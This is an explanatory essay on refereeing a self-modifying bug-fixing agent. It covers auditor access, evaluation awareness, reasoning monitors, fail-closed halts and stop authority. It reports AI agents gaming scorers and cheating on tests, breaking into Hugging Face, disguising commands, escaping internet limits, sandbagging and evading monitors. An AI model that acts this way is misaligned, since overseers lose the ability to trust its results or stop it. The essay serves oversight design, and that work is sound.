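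Agents nevertheless exploited lenient scorers four times, usually within one iteration. One task asked for the smallest neural network that could add two ten-digit numbers. An agent claimed to have reduced the network to one parameter, but it had rewritten four others as constants in the program, where the scorer didn't count them. In another task, a partial-credit formula gave an unconfirmed result a higher score than a confirmed one. In both cases, the agents found answers that scored higher than they should have, without altering the scorers.

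Ganesan admits that two of the verifiers remained exploitable for a full iteration before he fixed them. He saw no attempt to read the hidden data or escape a sandbox, but he didn't search the agents' records systematically and may have missed some. The gate for changes to the genome also had little testing. It graded only one change that the system had written for itself, which it rejected for roughly doubling the cost.

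In a later run, agents chose the problem and wrote the verifier themselves. The problem was to sort 31 inputs with as few comparisons as possible, and the best known design used 180. The agent that set up the scoring reversed the scale by mistake. A design with 186 comparisons scored 1.0, the record scored 0.455, and a new record of 179 would have scored 0.364. The kernel's validation, a hostile audit with 23 attempted exploits and an independent check of the final answer all missed the error. The error did no harm only because the agents found no valid design with fewer than 180 comparisons. Write protection would not have prevented it, because the scoring rule was already wrong when the agent set it up.

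The bug-fixing team can guard against such an error by scoring a harness it knows is worse, such as one with its test step removed. If the score goes up, something is wrong with the referee.

Ganesan also found a benefit in letting agents see some of the checking code. In a task on quantum circuits, two agents reported that the checker supplied for their own use crashed because it still contained placeholders. In two of the four exploits, the agents had mentioned the loophole in their reports before he noticed it in the scores. The bug-fixing team can keep much of this benefit by giving its agent a practice checker with a few public bugs, while the real scoring script and its cases stay on the server.

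### When the scorer becomes a target

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part. METR, an organisation that studies the capabilities and risks of AI systems, sent staff to OpenAI to investigate. According to its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. The attack grew out of efforts to find a general way to fool or tamper with the scorer.

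This finding is less certain than the break-in itself because it concerns apparent motive. Still, it shows that reading a scorer and changing it can be stages of the same effort, since an agent that learns how the scorer works may then know what to change or imitate. Protecting the answer key alone would not have removed what METR took to be the main reason for the attack.

It also shows that a referee's secrets need protection wherever an agent might look for them, including at companies that aren't running the test, such as Hugging Face in this case. The bug-fixing team should list every place that holds the scoring code or the hidden bugs, including backups, shared code repositories and suppliers' systems. The agent should have no login to any of them and, where possible, no network connection.

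Publishing the acceptance rule might remove one reason for an agent to look for it. But an agent trying to pass without doing the work would still have a reason to find out how the referee detects false repairs.

### Permissions for the bug-fixing agent

The team could set the agent's permissions as follows.

| Item | May the agent read it? | May the agent change it? | Who controls changes |
|---|---|---|---|
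| Acceptance rule, in plain words | Yes | No | The referee |
| Practice checker and public bugs | Yes | Only its own copy | The team |
| Hidden past bugs and their answers | No, except for a bug under test | No, but it may propose new cases | An engineer who has established the correct behaviour |
| Real scoring script and its settings | No | No | The referee |
| AI reviewer's prompt | Yes | Only by proposing a new version | The fixed replacement rule |
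| Verdicts on new harnesses | Accept or reject only | No | The scoring server |
| The agent's logs | Yes | It may add entries but not edit or delete them | The runtime, which sends a copy to the server |
| Harness now in use | Yes | Only by proposing a new version | The release server, after the referee approves |
| Release server | No | No | The team, with the referee's consent |

The exception for a bug under test is necessary because a candidate harness can't repair a bug without seeing it. The server should run each candidate in a temporary sandbox that contains the bug report and the faulty code but not the answer. The sandbox needs network access only to the language model. After the candidate submits its patch, the server should keep the logs for the referee and delete the sandbox. The agent that writes the next harness then receives only the verdict, so it can't collect the hidden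 bugs one test at a time.

The agent has to read the AI reviewer's prompt to suggest improvements to it, and may learn to write patches that win the reviewer's approval. The team can accept this risk because a candidate harness must also pass on the hidden bugs before it is put into use. If the team lets the reviewer decide alone, it should hide the prompt from the agent and stop the agent from proposing changes to it.

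## What the referee must be allowed to inspect

The referee may need to inspect much of the bug-fixing agent, even though the agent should see little of the referee. A referee that receives only finished patches can run them, but it can't find out how the agent produced them or which reviewer approved the current harness.

### Five levels of access

Each level in this table exposes a fault that a referee would miss at the levels above it.

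| Access level | What the referee can examine | A fault that first becomes visible |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Patches and the programs they repair | A patch silences an error message, but the program still loses data |
| Reasoning and tool logs | The agent's written reasoning, its commands and their results | The agent copied a correct patch from a newer copy of the project left on the disk |
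| Weights and activations | The model's learned parameters and the values it computes as it works | The model takes more care when it recognises a test, but never mentions this |
| Training data and history | What the model learned from, and every earlier harness and reviewer | A lax reviewer, since replaced, approved code that is still in use |
| Staff and internal documents | Plans, messages and the people who made the decisions | The team chose the pass mark after seeing the scores |

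The copied patch works, so a referee who runs it will find nothing wrong, but it is no evidence that the agent can repair a bug nobody has fixed. Similarly, a referee can't tell from a complete set of scores when the team chose the pass mark. METR (2025) met this problem when it reviewed OpenAI's risk tests for its gpt-oss models. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for dangerous biological and chemical capability in advance, but it didn't share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or the procedure.

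A referee may have access at one level but not at the one before it. For example, a team that rents its model from another company can hand over every document and harness version but not the weights. The usual labels for access can also be misleading. "Grey-box" access can mean a partial view of a model's internals, such as its output probabilities. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), it means logs, prompts and records of tool use, without the weights. An access agreement should therefore list the files and systems the referee can inspect.

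### The case against outputs alone

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) is an early full statement of the case for letting auditors inspect more than a system's outputs. An AI system accepts too many possible inputs to test them all, so queries can reveal failures but can't rule them out without further assumptions. Auditors also tend to miss failures they don't think to look for. A developer who knows the test cases can correct the model's answers to them and leave the underlying flaw in place. A referee who sees only outputs also can't tell which component is responsible for them. If a filter removes the agent's worst patches, for example, the referee can't judge whether the model behind it is good.

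An auditor who has the weights can calculate which changes to an input would push the model towards a failure. The auditor can also fine-tune the model, which sometimes brings back a harmful ability that the developer had tried to remove. Casper and colleagues give the example of checking whether a model adapts its answers to a user's politics. Outputs can show only that it didn't do so in the cases tested. If no classifier could recover the user's politics from the model's activations, that would be stronger evidence that the model doesn't adapt, though Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the methods for reading activations are imperfect. They also want auditors to see code, training data and internal test results, which help auditors trace a fault to its source and choose tests that the developer hasn't run.

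*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that access to outputs is the necessary minimum. Outputs come from the system people will use, and access to them carries fewer risks than deeper access. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' argument, since a necessary minimum may not be sufficient.

The more recent dispute is about how much deeper access adds. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied each auditor's size, the number of queries it could make and how much of the audited model it could see.

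In one task, auditors estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. For larger auditors, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap depends only on the model's outputs, so the outputs contain the information needed to estimate it.

Access mattered more in the second task, where the auditor had to detect deception. The developer sometimes reported the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues measured detection by the chance that the auditor rates a random dishonest response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so guessing scores 0.5. Auditors who saw only outputs scored about 0.5 no matter how many queries they had.

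In the third task, auditors had to detect lies in the output of four large language models. They scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no access to the hidden layers, and 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and access to one hidden layer. With 3,000 transcripts and one layer, they scored 0.98, and access to more layers barely raised the score. But auditors with the most data and full access averaged only 0.67 on kinds of lie they hadn't trained on, and for one kind, more access made detection worse.

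For the bug-fixing agent, this suggests using more test bugs to measure the repair rate, and deeper access to check whether someone is misreporting the results. The evidence is limited, because the first two tasks used small classifiers with five input features, and a better auditor might do more with the same access. The study also did not vary access to logs, harness history or staff.

### Which reviewer approved which version

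A snapshot contains the current harness and the current reviewer, but a different reviewer may have approved much of that harness. In this example history, the reviewer reads only the changes in each new version.

| Harness | Change | Reviewer that approved it |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | Tells the reviewer to ignore changes to test files | Strict |
| 22 | Deletes 40 slow tests that the agent used to run before submitting a patch | Lax |
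| 23 | Restores the reviewer's old instructions | Lax |

A referee who arrives after harness 23 finds a strict reviewer and an approval for every change. The 40 tests are still missing, and the strict reviewer never considered their removal. If the referee can inspect the history, they can see that harness 22 needs another review.

The referee needs more than the saved patches and reviewers that the team needs for rescoring. The record of each approval should also identify the harness, its predecessor, the exact reviewer and the material the reviewer read. The material matters because an agent may change what its reviewers see, as the Ouroboros agent did when it rewrote the code that assembles material for review. Each record can include a hash of the one before, so that altering an old record would change every later hash. If the referee keeps the latest hash, nobody can change the earlier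 records without being detected.

The referee should arrange access before anything goes wrong. *AI Forensics* notes that an outside team called in after an incident typically starts with only the model's inputs and outputs, and needs the owner's cooperation for anything more.

An approval also has to expire. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that changes to a system can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions change. For the bug-fixing agent, an approval could name one harness and one reviewer, and lapse when either changes.

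### When the agent recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's tendency to recognise a test and perhaps act differently because of it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites the UK AI Security Institute's measurements of it in two Anthropic models, since superseded. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified evaluations 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 45.5% of the time. But Opus 4.5 mentioned being evaluated without being asked 11.0% of the time, and Opus 4.6 only 2.3%. A referee who searched only for such remarks would have concluded that awareness had declined.

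Recognition may not change behaviour much, though *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that awareness expressed in the reasoning of open-weight models had little effect on their benchmark answers, but Aranguri and Bloom found that it made one model, Kimi K2.5, refuse more requests on a safety benchmark.

If behaviour does change, more testing won't remove the error. Suppose the agent recognises a share r of tests, fails at rate f₀ on those, and fails at rate f₁ on the others and in ordinary work. Then

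measured failure rate = r f₀ + (1 − r) f₁.

Suppose the agent fails on 10% of ordinary repairs but never on a test it recognises, and let r be the share of tests it recognises. If r is 12.5%, the referee measures a failure rate of about 8.8%. If r is 45.5%, the measured rate is about 5.5%. Running thousands more tests would make that 5.5% estimate more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to 10%. A referee who sees only test outputs doesn't know r and so can't correct for it.

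Access to activations could help, but current tools aren't reliable. Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it took a prompt for an evaluation, without mentioning this in its reasoning. On a set of exam questions, the model put the sign in 99.7% of its answers and mentioned a test question in its reasoning for 17.0%. They then tried three families of tools for reading activations, all built without knowledge of what the sign meant. None consistently beat chance at predicting when the sign would appear.

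The sign worked poorly in agentic tasks, where a model uses tools over many steps. Even when the prompt said that the task was an evaluation, the sign appeared in only 6.3% of runs on one agentic benchmark and 0.4% on another. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about what a coding agent recognises.

A referee with the weights can also strengthen or weaken the pattern of activations associated with tests and see whether the patches get worse. Donnelly and colleagues cite work by Abdelnabi and Salem in which such changes altered safety-related behaviour, though the size and direction of the effect varied between models.

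A referee without access to the weights can make tests harder to recognise. It can send past bugs through the same queue and in the same format as new reports. The temporary sandbox for hidden bugs could also reveal a test, so the agent should do its ordinary repairs in an identical sandbox.

### How much the agent's reasoning reveals

Reading a model's reasoning has helped referees. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) credits an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning with detecting many cases of cheating. The review also helped METR conclude that the model probably wasn't underperforming on purpose. OpenAI's answers to a checklist made METR more confident that its results weren't misleading.

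This source of evidence may be getting weaker. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (3 September 2026) reports that monitors are less able to detect misbehaviour from Astra's written reasoning than from GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. In some tests it underperformed on purpose without being detected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks.

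OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking reasoning, and its other evaluations suggest that Astra violates safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor. A lower violation rate is compatible with the earlier findings, because a model can misbehave less often and still be harder to catch when it does.

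A referee should give less weight to reasoning that contains nothing suspicious when a misbehaving agent is less likely to reveal itself there. Suppose a misbehaving agent would reveal itself in its reasoning 90% of the time, and an honest agent's reasoning would never look suspicious. Clean reasoning then cuts the odds of misbehaviour to a tenth of what they were. If the misbehaving agent would reveal itself just half the time, clean reasoning only halves the odds.

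Future designs could make the problem worse. Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly. According to Fortune (2026), several AI safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies extending the technique until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all.

Tool logs provide a partial check on the reasoning, but agents can falsify them too. In its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined, in which an agent had made one command look like another. All of these disguises were small, obvious experiments. The bug-fixing agent's referee should compare the logs with records made outside the sandbox, such as those of the server that supplies software packages.

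### What METR could check at OpenAI

METR's investigation shows what access to a leading company can look like. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices in late July and August 2026. OpenAI had planned for two days and invited them back twice. They agreed to answer seven questions about the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July.

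The investigators read, largely with the help of AI, about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' unedited reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could request more data, and OpenAI supplied it several times.

OpenAI selected the first set of about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators noted that this set was incomplete, and OpenAI later provided a broader one. To test its coverage, they picked 100 random messages from the agents' message board and looked for the transcript that contained each one. They concluded that the transcripts captured a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Any referee that depends on files the company selects can use this method if it has a second source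 to compare them with.

The investigators couldn't query the internal model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its planned remedies and the later compromise of its own infrastructure. The investigators couldn't examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern or how it had arisen in training. The Decoder reported that METR had wanted such investigations to cover the role of training. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from the published report.

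METR nevertheless considers the exercise an excellent precedent. The exercise produced detailed evidence about what the agents had done and why, but only weak evidence about whether the same thing could happen again.

### What access costs

Deeper access increases the risk that a company's trade secrets will leak, including through the referee's own computers. METR (2026) reported that someone had stolen an API key, a credential for using an AI company's models, from a researcher's personal cloud machine. METR revoked the researcher's access, alerted the company and tightened its rules on where staff may keep credentials. It found no compromise beyond that key.

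Casper and colleagues propose letting auditors run their analyses through an interface that never releases the weights. Auditors who need direct access could work in a secure room at the company, under confidentiality agreements and conflict-of-interest rules like those for financial auditors. The interface needs careful design, because some combinations of results would let an auditor reconstruct the weights. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, or having an AI system summarise it.

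The referee's secrets can leak too. When a referee runs its tests on the developer's computers, the developer may be able to record them and train the next version to pass. Casper and colleagues discuss a proposal that would reduce this exposure, in which auditors develop their tests on a mock copy of the model and data, then submit them to run on the real system. As with Freivalds' test, the bug-fixing agent's referee should send its tests only once the candidate is final, which it can ensure by recording the candidate's hash first. It should also stop using any test that the developer could have seen.

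The referee may also come to depend on the developer's tools. Casper and colleagues point out that without them, auditors might spend weeks recreating the code and settings needed for fine-tuning. But the METR investigators, who had too much material to read themselves, used about $400,000 worth of free access to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also taken part in the attack. Its analysis often reflected the viewpoint of the agents it was analysing. In one case, it didn't make clear that an agent was being deceptive when it used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with a harmless-looking description. METR saw no specific case of the model lying but couldn't rule it out.

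The investigators checked samples by hand and changed their prompts, which helped somewhat. Using a model from another company would avoid relying on a participant in the incident, though that model might share some of the same blind spots. The referee depends even more on an AI system when it summarises secret material, because the referee can't compare the summary with the original. At least one person on the referee's side should be able to read a random sample of the originals, in the company's secure room if necessary.

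## Authority to declare failure and stop the system

A referee can inspect everything and reach the right verdict without affecting which harnesses the agent uses. Suppose the referee's verdict on each new harness goes into a report, while every harness that the agent's own reviewer approves goes into use. The reviewer's decision then stands even when the referee disagrees, so the system being judged still makes the final decision about itself.

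The referee's report may still persuade someone to act, particularly if customers or journalists read it. But the outcome then depends on that person, because the referee has no authority to stop the system.

### From defining failure to permitting a restart

Failure authority consists of several powers, which different people can hold. For the bug-fixing agent, the division could look like this:

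| Power | What it means for the agent | Who should hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Define failure | Decide, for example, that a patch which only hides an error message has failed | The referee |
| Record it | Enter the failure in a log that the agent can't edit | The referee's server, automatically |
| Block a version | Withhold the signature without which the release server won't install a harness | The referee |
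| Halt a running process | Stop the agent and everything it has started | The referee, the team or an automatic monitor, each acting alone |
| Restore an earlier version | Reinstall a harness that passed | The team, from versions that the referee accepts |
| Permit restart | Decide that the agent may run again | The referee, after hearing the team |

More people should be able to stop the agent than to restart it, because an unnecessary halt usually wastes some time, while a mistaken restart can repeat the harm. Pu and colleagues recommend that a candidate version be unable to modify whatever controls final approval, permissions and recovery. They infer this from known cases of tampering and note that its effectiveness still needs testing.

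Restoring an earlier version can be difficult because the fault may be older than the version that exposed it. Pu and colleagues report that in Roesner and Kohno's experiment, the inherited instruction to skip certificate checks disappeared only when a benchmark explicitly penalised the insecure code. A referee therefore has to find the last version without the fault, which may be much older than the last version before the alarm. Reinstalling an old harness also doesn't remove patches that customers already use.

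### How much depends on the definition

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any public model it had tested with the same harness. It counted exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task disallowed as cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

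The result depended on how METR treated those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The same model, on the same tasks, could therefore have a horizon of under half a day or more than eleven days. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks.

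How best to score cheating depends on what the referee wants to know. Cheating is a failure if the referee is judging whether the model can be relied on to do the work as instructed. But counting every cheat as a failure may understate how dangerous the model could be, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. METR concluded that the model fell short of OpenAI's critical threshold for AI self-improvement, but it based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

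How the referee counts exploits could decide whether the bug-fixing agent's new harness goes into use. Suppose the harness repairs 50 of 100 test bugs properly, fails on 30 and passes the other 20 by exploiting the test script. Its success rate is 50% if exploits count as failures, 62.5% if the referee discards them and 70% if they count as successes. With a pass mark of 60%, the harness fails only if exploits count as failures.

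The referee should therefore set the definition before anyone sees the scores, and publish it with the acceptance rule. METR notes that prompts and the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so a vague rule may cause some of the cheating it is meant to detect. The log should also list exploits separately from ordinary failures, so anyone can recalculate the result under another definition.

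### When the referee is silent

A referee can crash, lose its network connection or take too long. The system is fail-open if the agent then continues as though it had permission, and fail-closed if nothing proceeds. The hooks in EvoTrias, for example, fail open when the whole check times out, so an agent that slows the checks enough can avoid the rules.

Engineers have long used watchdog timers to deal with systems that stop responding. A watchdog timer, often in separate hardware, counts down while a computer works, and the main program has to reset it regularly. If the program freezes, the count reaches zero and the timer restarts the machine or puts it into a safe state.

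If the agent itself resets the timer, the timer shows only that the agent is still running, which it can do while causing damage. A fail-closed referee must therefore do the resetting. For example, the referee could renew the agent's permission every minute, and the permission would lapse after three minutes without a renewal. A small program outside the agent's control would enforce the limit. If the referee broke down, the agent could run for at most three more minutes.

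If the system fails closed, a referee that is out of service 1% of the time will stop the agent for about seven hours a month. Stopping can also do harm if the agent is halfway through changing a customer's database, so the designers need to define a safe state, perhaps by making each change complete or reversible. Failing closed is least disruptive when the referee controls only which new versions go into use, because the old harness can keep working in the meantime.

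People can follow a fail-closed rule too. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes one for training runs and tests. When a monitor finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An unresolved alarm therefore stops the activity, provided the teams comply.

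On 20 September 2026, a month after OpenAI published this rule, an agent in training found a way to send questions to a public chatbot, although it was not supposed to have internet access. The monitor raised an alert after 15 minutes, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, which left staff confused about whether to stop it. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). If the alert had the highest priority, the run should have been paused about two hours earlier under the 30-minute rule.

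Acknowledging an alert shows that someone has seen it, but not that the activity is safe. The bug-fixing agent's timer should keep running after an acknowledgement and stop only on a recorded finding that the alarm was false.

### A separate route for the stop command

A stop command must not pass through the process it is supposed to stop. If an operator types "stop" into the agent's conversation, the harness has to read the message and act on it. But the harness may be waiting for a long test to finish, or a recent rewrite may have broken the code that handles the command. In either case, the command fails just when the operator needs it, even if the agent does not resist.

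Operating systems provide a more reliable way to stop a program. On Linux and similar systems, a program may catch, delay or ignore an operator's termination signal. If the operator sends a kill signal instead, the program cannot catch it, and the operating system ends the process. The supervisor in Ouroboros likewise stops the agent from outside.

Even this may leave some of the agent's work running. Pu and colleagues warn that an intervention may not reach processes to which the agent has delegated tasks, and they want tests to cover queued actions, memory and permissions. The bug-fixing agent might have started a job on a rented server, and that job would keep running after the agent's local processes were killed. The referee can deal with this by controlling the credentials such jobs need. If each credential expires after ten minutes and only the referee's server can renew it, a job loses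 its access soon after the referee stops renewing credentials, even if nobody knows the job exists.

### Shutdown systems in chemical plants

Chemical plants and refineries separate ordinary control from emergency shutdown. The ordinary controls keep temperature, pressure and flow near their intended values. The shutdown system has sensors, a logic unit that compares their readings with a limit, and devices such as valves that bring the plant to a safe state. IEC 61511, the international standard for such systems in the process industries, requires enough separation that a fault in the ordinary controls doesn't compromise the shutdown system.

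If a shutdown system shares a sensor with the controls, a single fault can cause a danger and hide it. When a shared pressure sensor sticks at a low reading, the controls add heat because the pressure appears too low, and the shutdown never starts because the reading never reaches the limit. Under the standard, designers may share a device in this way only if an analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable. The bug-fixing agent would have the same weakness if its shutdown program relied on the agent's own logs. The program could instead read the records of a separate network gateway and cut the connection.

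After a shutdown, the plant normally stays in its safe state until someone resets it, even if the reading returns to normal. Plants normally also have a manual stop, such as an emergency button, that works without the logic unit.

A shutdown system may sit unused for years, so a fault in it can go unnoticed. If unnoticed faults occur at a rate λ and engineers test the system at intervals of T, the average probability that it won't work when needed is approximately λT/2. At an illustrative rate of one fault in ten years, this probability is 5% with yearly tests and about 0.4% with monthly tests. The formula assumes the system doesn't change between tests, which isn't true of an agent that rewrites its harness. Pu and colleagues recommend repeating stop and rollback tests after each update, and again after the system has used a changed improvement procedure.

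### When a halt is worth its cost

Let p be the probability of a serious failure if the agent continues, L the loss it would cause and C the cost of a halt. If a halt would certainly prevent the loss, the referee should order one when

pL > C, or p > C/L.

Suppose a halt does 2 units of harm and a serious failure does 100. The referee should then stop the agent whenever the probability of a serious failure is above 2/100, or 2%, even if it is 97% likely that nothing is wrong.

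If a halt prevents only a fraction s of the loss, the threshold is higher and the rule becomes p > C/(sL). For example, if the faulty patch has already reached half the customers, s is 0.5 and the threshold rises to 4%. A halt with a smaller C has a lower threshold. Holding back one suspicious patch might have a C of 0.1, so it would be worthwhile at any probability above 0.1% if it prevented the whole loss.

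The estimates of p and L will often be rough, but the rule still explains why a referee shouldn't wait for proof of danger. OpenAI has acted on a similar principle. In August 2026 it told Axios that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in its Astra model, and for that reason it paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI writes in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it has treated models as having crossed a danger threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence.

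### Why people override the referee

A referee that follows this rule will raise many false alarms. Suppose that 1% of the agent's new harnesses contain a serious fault, and that the referee raises an alarm for 90% of the faulty ones and 5% of the others. Out of 1,000 harnesses, it would raise 9 correct alarms and about 50 false ones.

After an alarm, the probability of a serious fault is 9/58.5, or about 15%. This is well above the 2% threshold, so the right policy is to halt every time. Doing so causes losses of about 117 and prevents losses of 900. But the people who handle the halts will find nothing wrong about five times out of six. If they start ignoring half of the alarms at random, they avoid about 58 in losses from halts but lose 450 through the failures they let pass.

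After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, its chief electronics technician testified that the crew had stopped the general alarm from sounding automatically so that false alarms wouldn't wake people at night. The decision would have seemed sensible each time it kept a false alarm from sounding.

A second check can make halts more credible. If an alarm only holds back the new harness, and a full halt requires an independent check with the same error rates to confirm the alarm, the number of full halts falls from about 58 to about 11. Three-quarters of these are justified. But the second check also wrongly clears about one of the nine faulty harnesses. On these figures, the extra failures add 90 to the total loss and the avoided halts remove about 96, so the direct gain is small. The main benefit is that people have more reason to obey a halt. If the two checks tend to make the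 same mistakes, the second will confirm many false alarms and the benefit will shrink.

OpenAI's monitors work in stages too. Detectors that inspect the model's internal activity run on every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more computing power. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used for the inference it covers.

A narrower halt is also less tempting to override. The referee can hold back a suspicious patch while the agent works on other bugs. It should stop the whole agent only when the fault could affect the agent's other work or when the agent may be interfering with the referee.

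Time limits prevent a halt from continuing just because nobody has looked at it. For a minor halt, the referee might have four hours to give a written reason, and work resumes if none is given. After a serious alarm, the agent should stay stopped when the deadline passes, and the case should go to a more senior person, because automatic resumption would make the arrangement fail-open.

The team should also be able to appeal, preferably to someone who neither ordered the halt nor is responsible for the delivery date. The agent stays stopped during the appeal, at least for the disputed action. The referee can learn from the outcomes which kinds of alarm are usually wrong and adjust those without weakening the rest.

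In some products, OpenAI gives this role to the user. *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that OpenAI's safety checks will sometimes stop legitimate work. When the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, it may ask the user to review the action before continuing. When another company's software calls the model directly, the task stops. The user can quickly correct a false alarm, but also wants the task finished and may approve the action without much thought.

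### What NASA's technical authority was for

The stopping threshold also depends on who bears the costs. In the example above, suppose the bug-fixing team bears the whole cost of a halt, which is 2, but only 10 of the loss of 100, because the rest falls on customers. For the team, a halt is worthwhile only when the probability of failure is above 2/10, or 20%, rather than 2/100, or 2%. A team acting in its own interest will therefore accept risks up to ten times greater than it should. A referee who is blamed for every failure but bears none of the cost of halts has the opposite incentive and will stop the agent too often.

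NASA faced this problem in its space shuttle programme. *Columbia* broke up during its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had struck the left wing during launch. Foam had fallen off on earlier flights, and managers had grown used to treating it as a maintenance problem rather than a threat to the crew. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers asked for images of the wing, but managers didn't obtain them.

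The programme's managers were responsible for cost and schedule, and the programme could also waive its own technical requirements. The board that investigated the accident recommended transferring this power to an independent technical authority, which would set the requirements and be the only body able to grant waivers. The authority would also decide which events counted as anomalies and independently verify that the shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

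For the bug-fixing agent, permission to install a harness that has failed the referee's test is equivalent to a waiver, and deciding that a recurring fault no longer counts as a failure is equivalent to reclassifying foam. The team's manager may have good reasons for wanting either, but someone with no delivery date to meet should decide. NASA's authority was still part of the agency, so it could be independent of the shuttle programme but not of NASA's overall interests.

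### What AI companies have done with their own authority

OpenAI has used its internal authority to stop work several times since July 2026. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, it stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet, then restored this work one part at a time. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. The company says the new security standards have caused "great cost and delays" in its research.

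After the incident on 20 September, OpenAI stopped the affected run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them with tools. It decided never to resume training the model from the affected run, even though the reward signal had correctly penalised what the agent did. During the pause, OpenAI used teams of agents to attack its own defences, fixed the weaknesses they found and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It resumed training other frontier models on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

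OpenAI also blocks versions of its own models. GPT-6 Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation before anyone inside the company could use it, according to OpenAI's safety overview. In late September the company shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in its predecessor and a tendency to act beyond the authorised task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The company had been trying to make the model more persistent on difficult tasks, which made it harder to keep within its limits.

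OpenAI made all of these decisions itself, which is evidence for internal authority. The company gave up time and a planned product because of its own tests. Its staff could stop a training run within hours, whereas outsiders might first have had to learn that the run existed. The staff also knew which systems to isolate and which work could safely continue.

The same events show the weakness of leaving every power with one company. OpenAI decided what counted as a failure, when the fault was repaired and when to restart. Its repairs after July weren't enough. The September escape was the first OpenAI reported after announcing stronger security in August (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). An outside group, Transluce, also found evidence that one of OpenAI's agents may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September.

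Outsiders also hadn't confirmed all of the later repairs. METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified this (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

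METR couldn't have stopped GPT-5.6 Sol's release. OpenAI also had the legal right to block any of METR's conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR says it changed none of its conclusions after OpenAI's review, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

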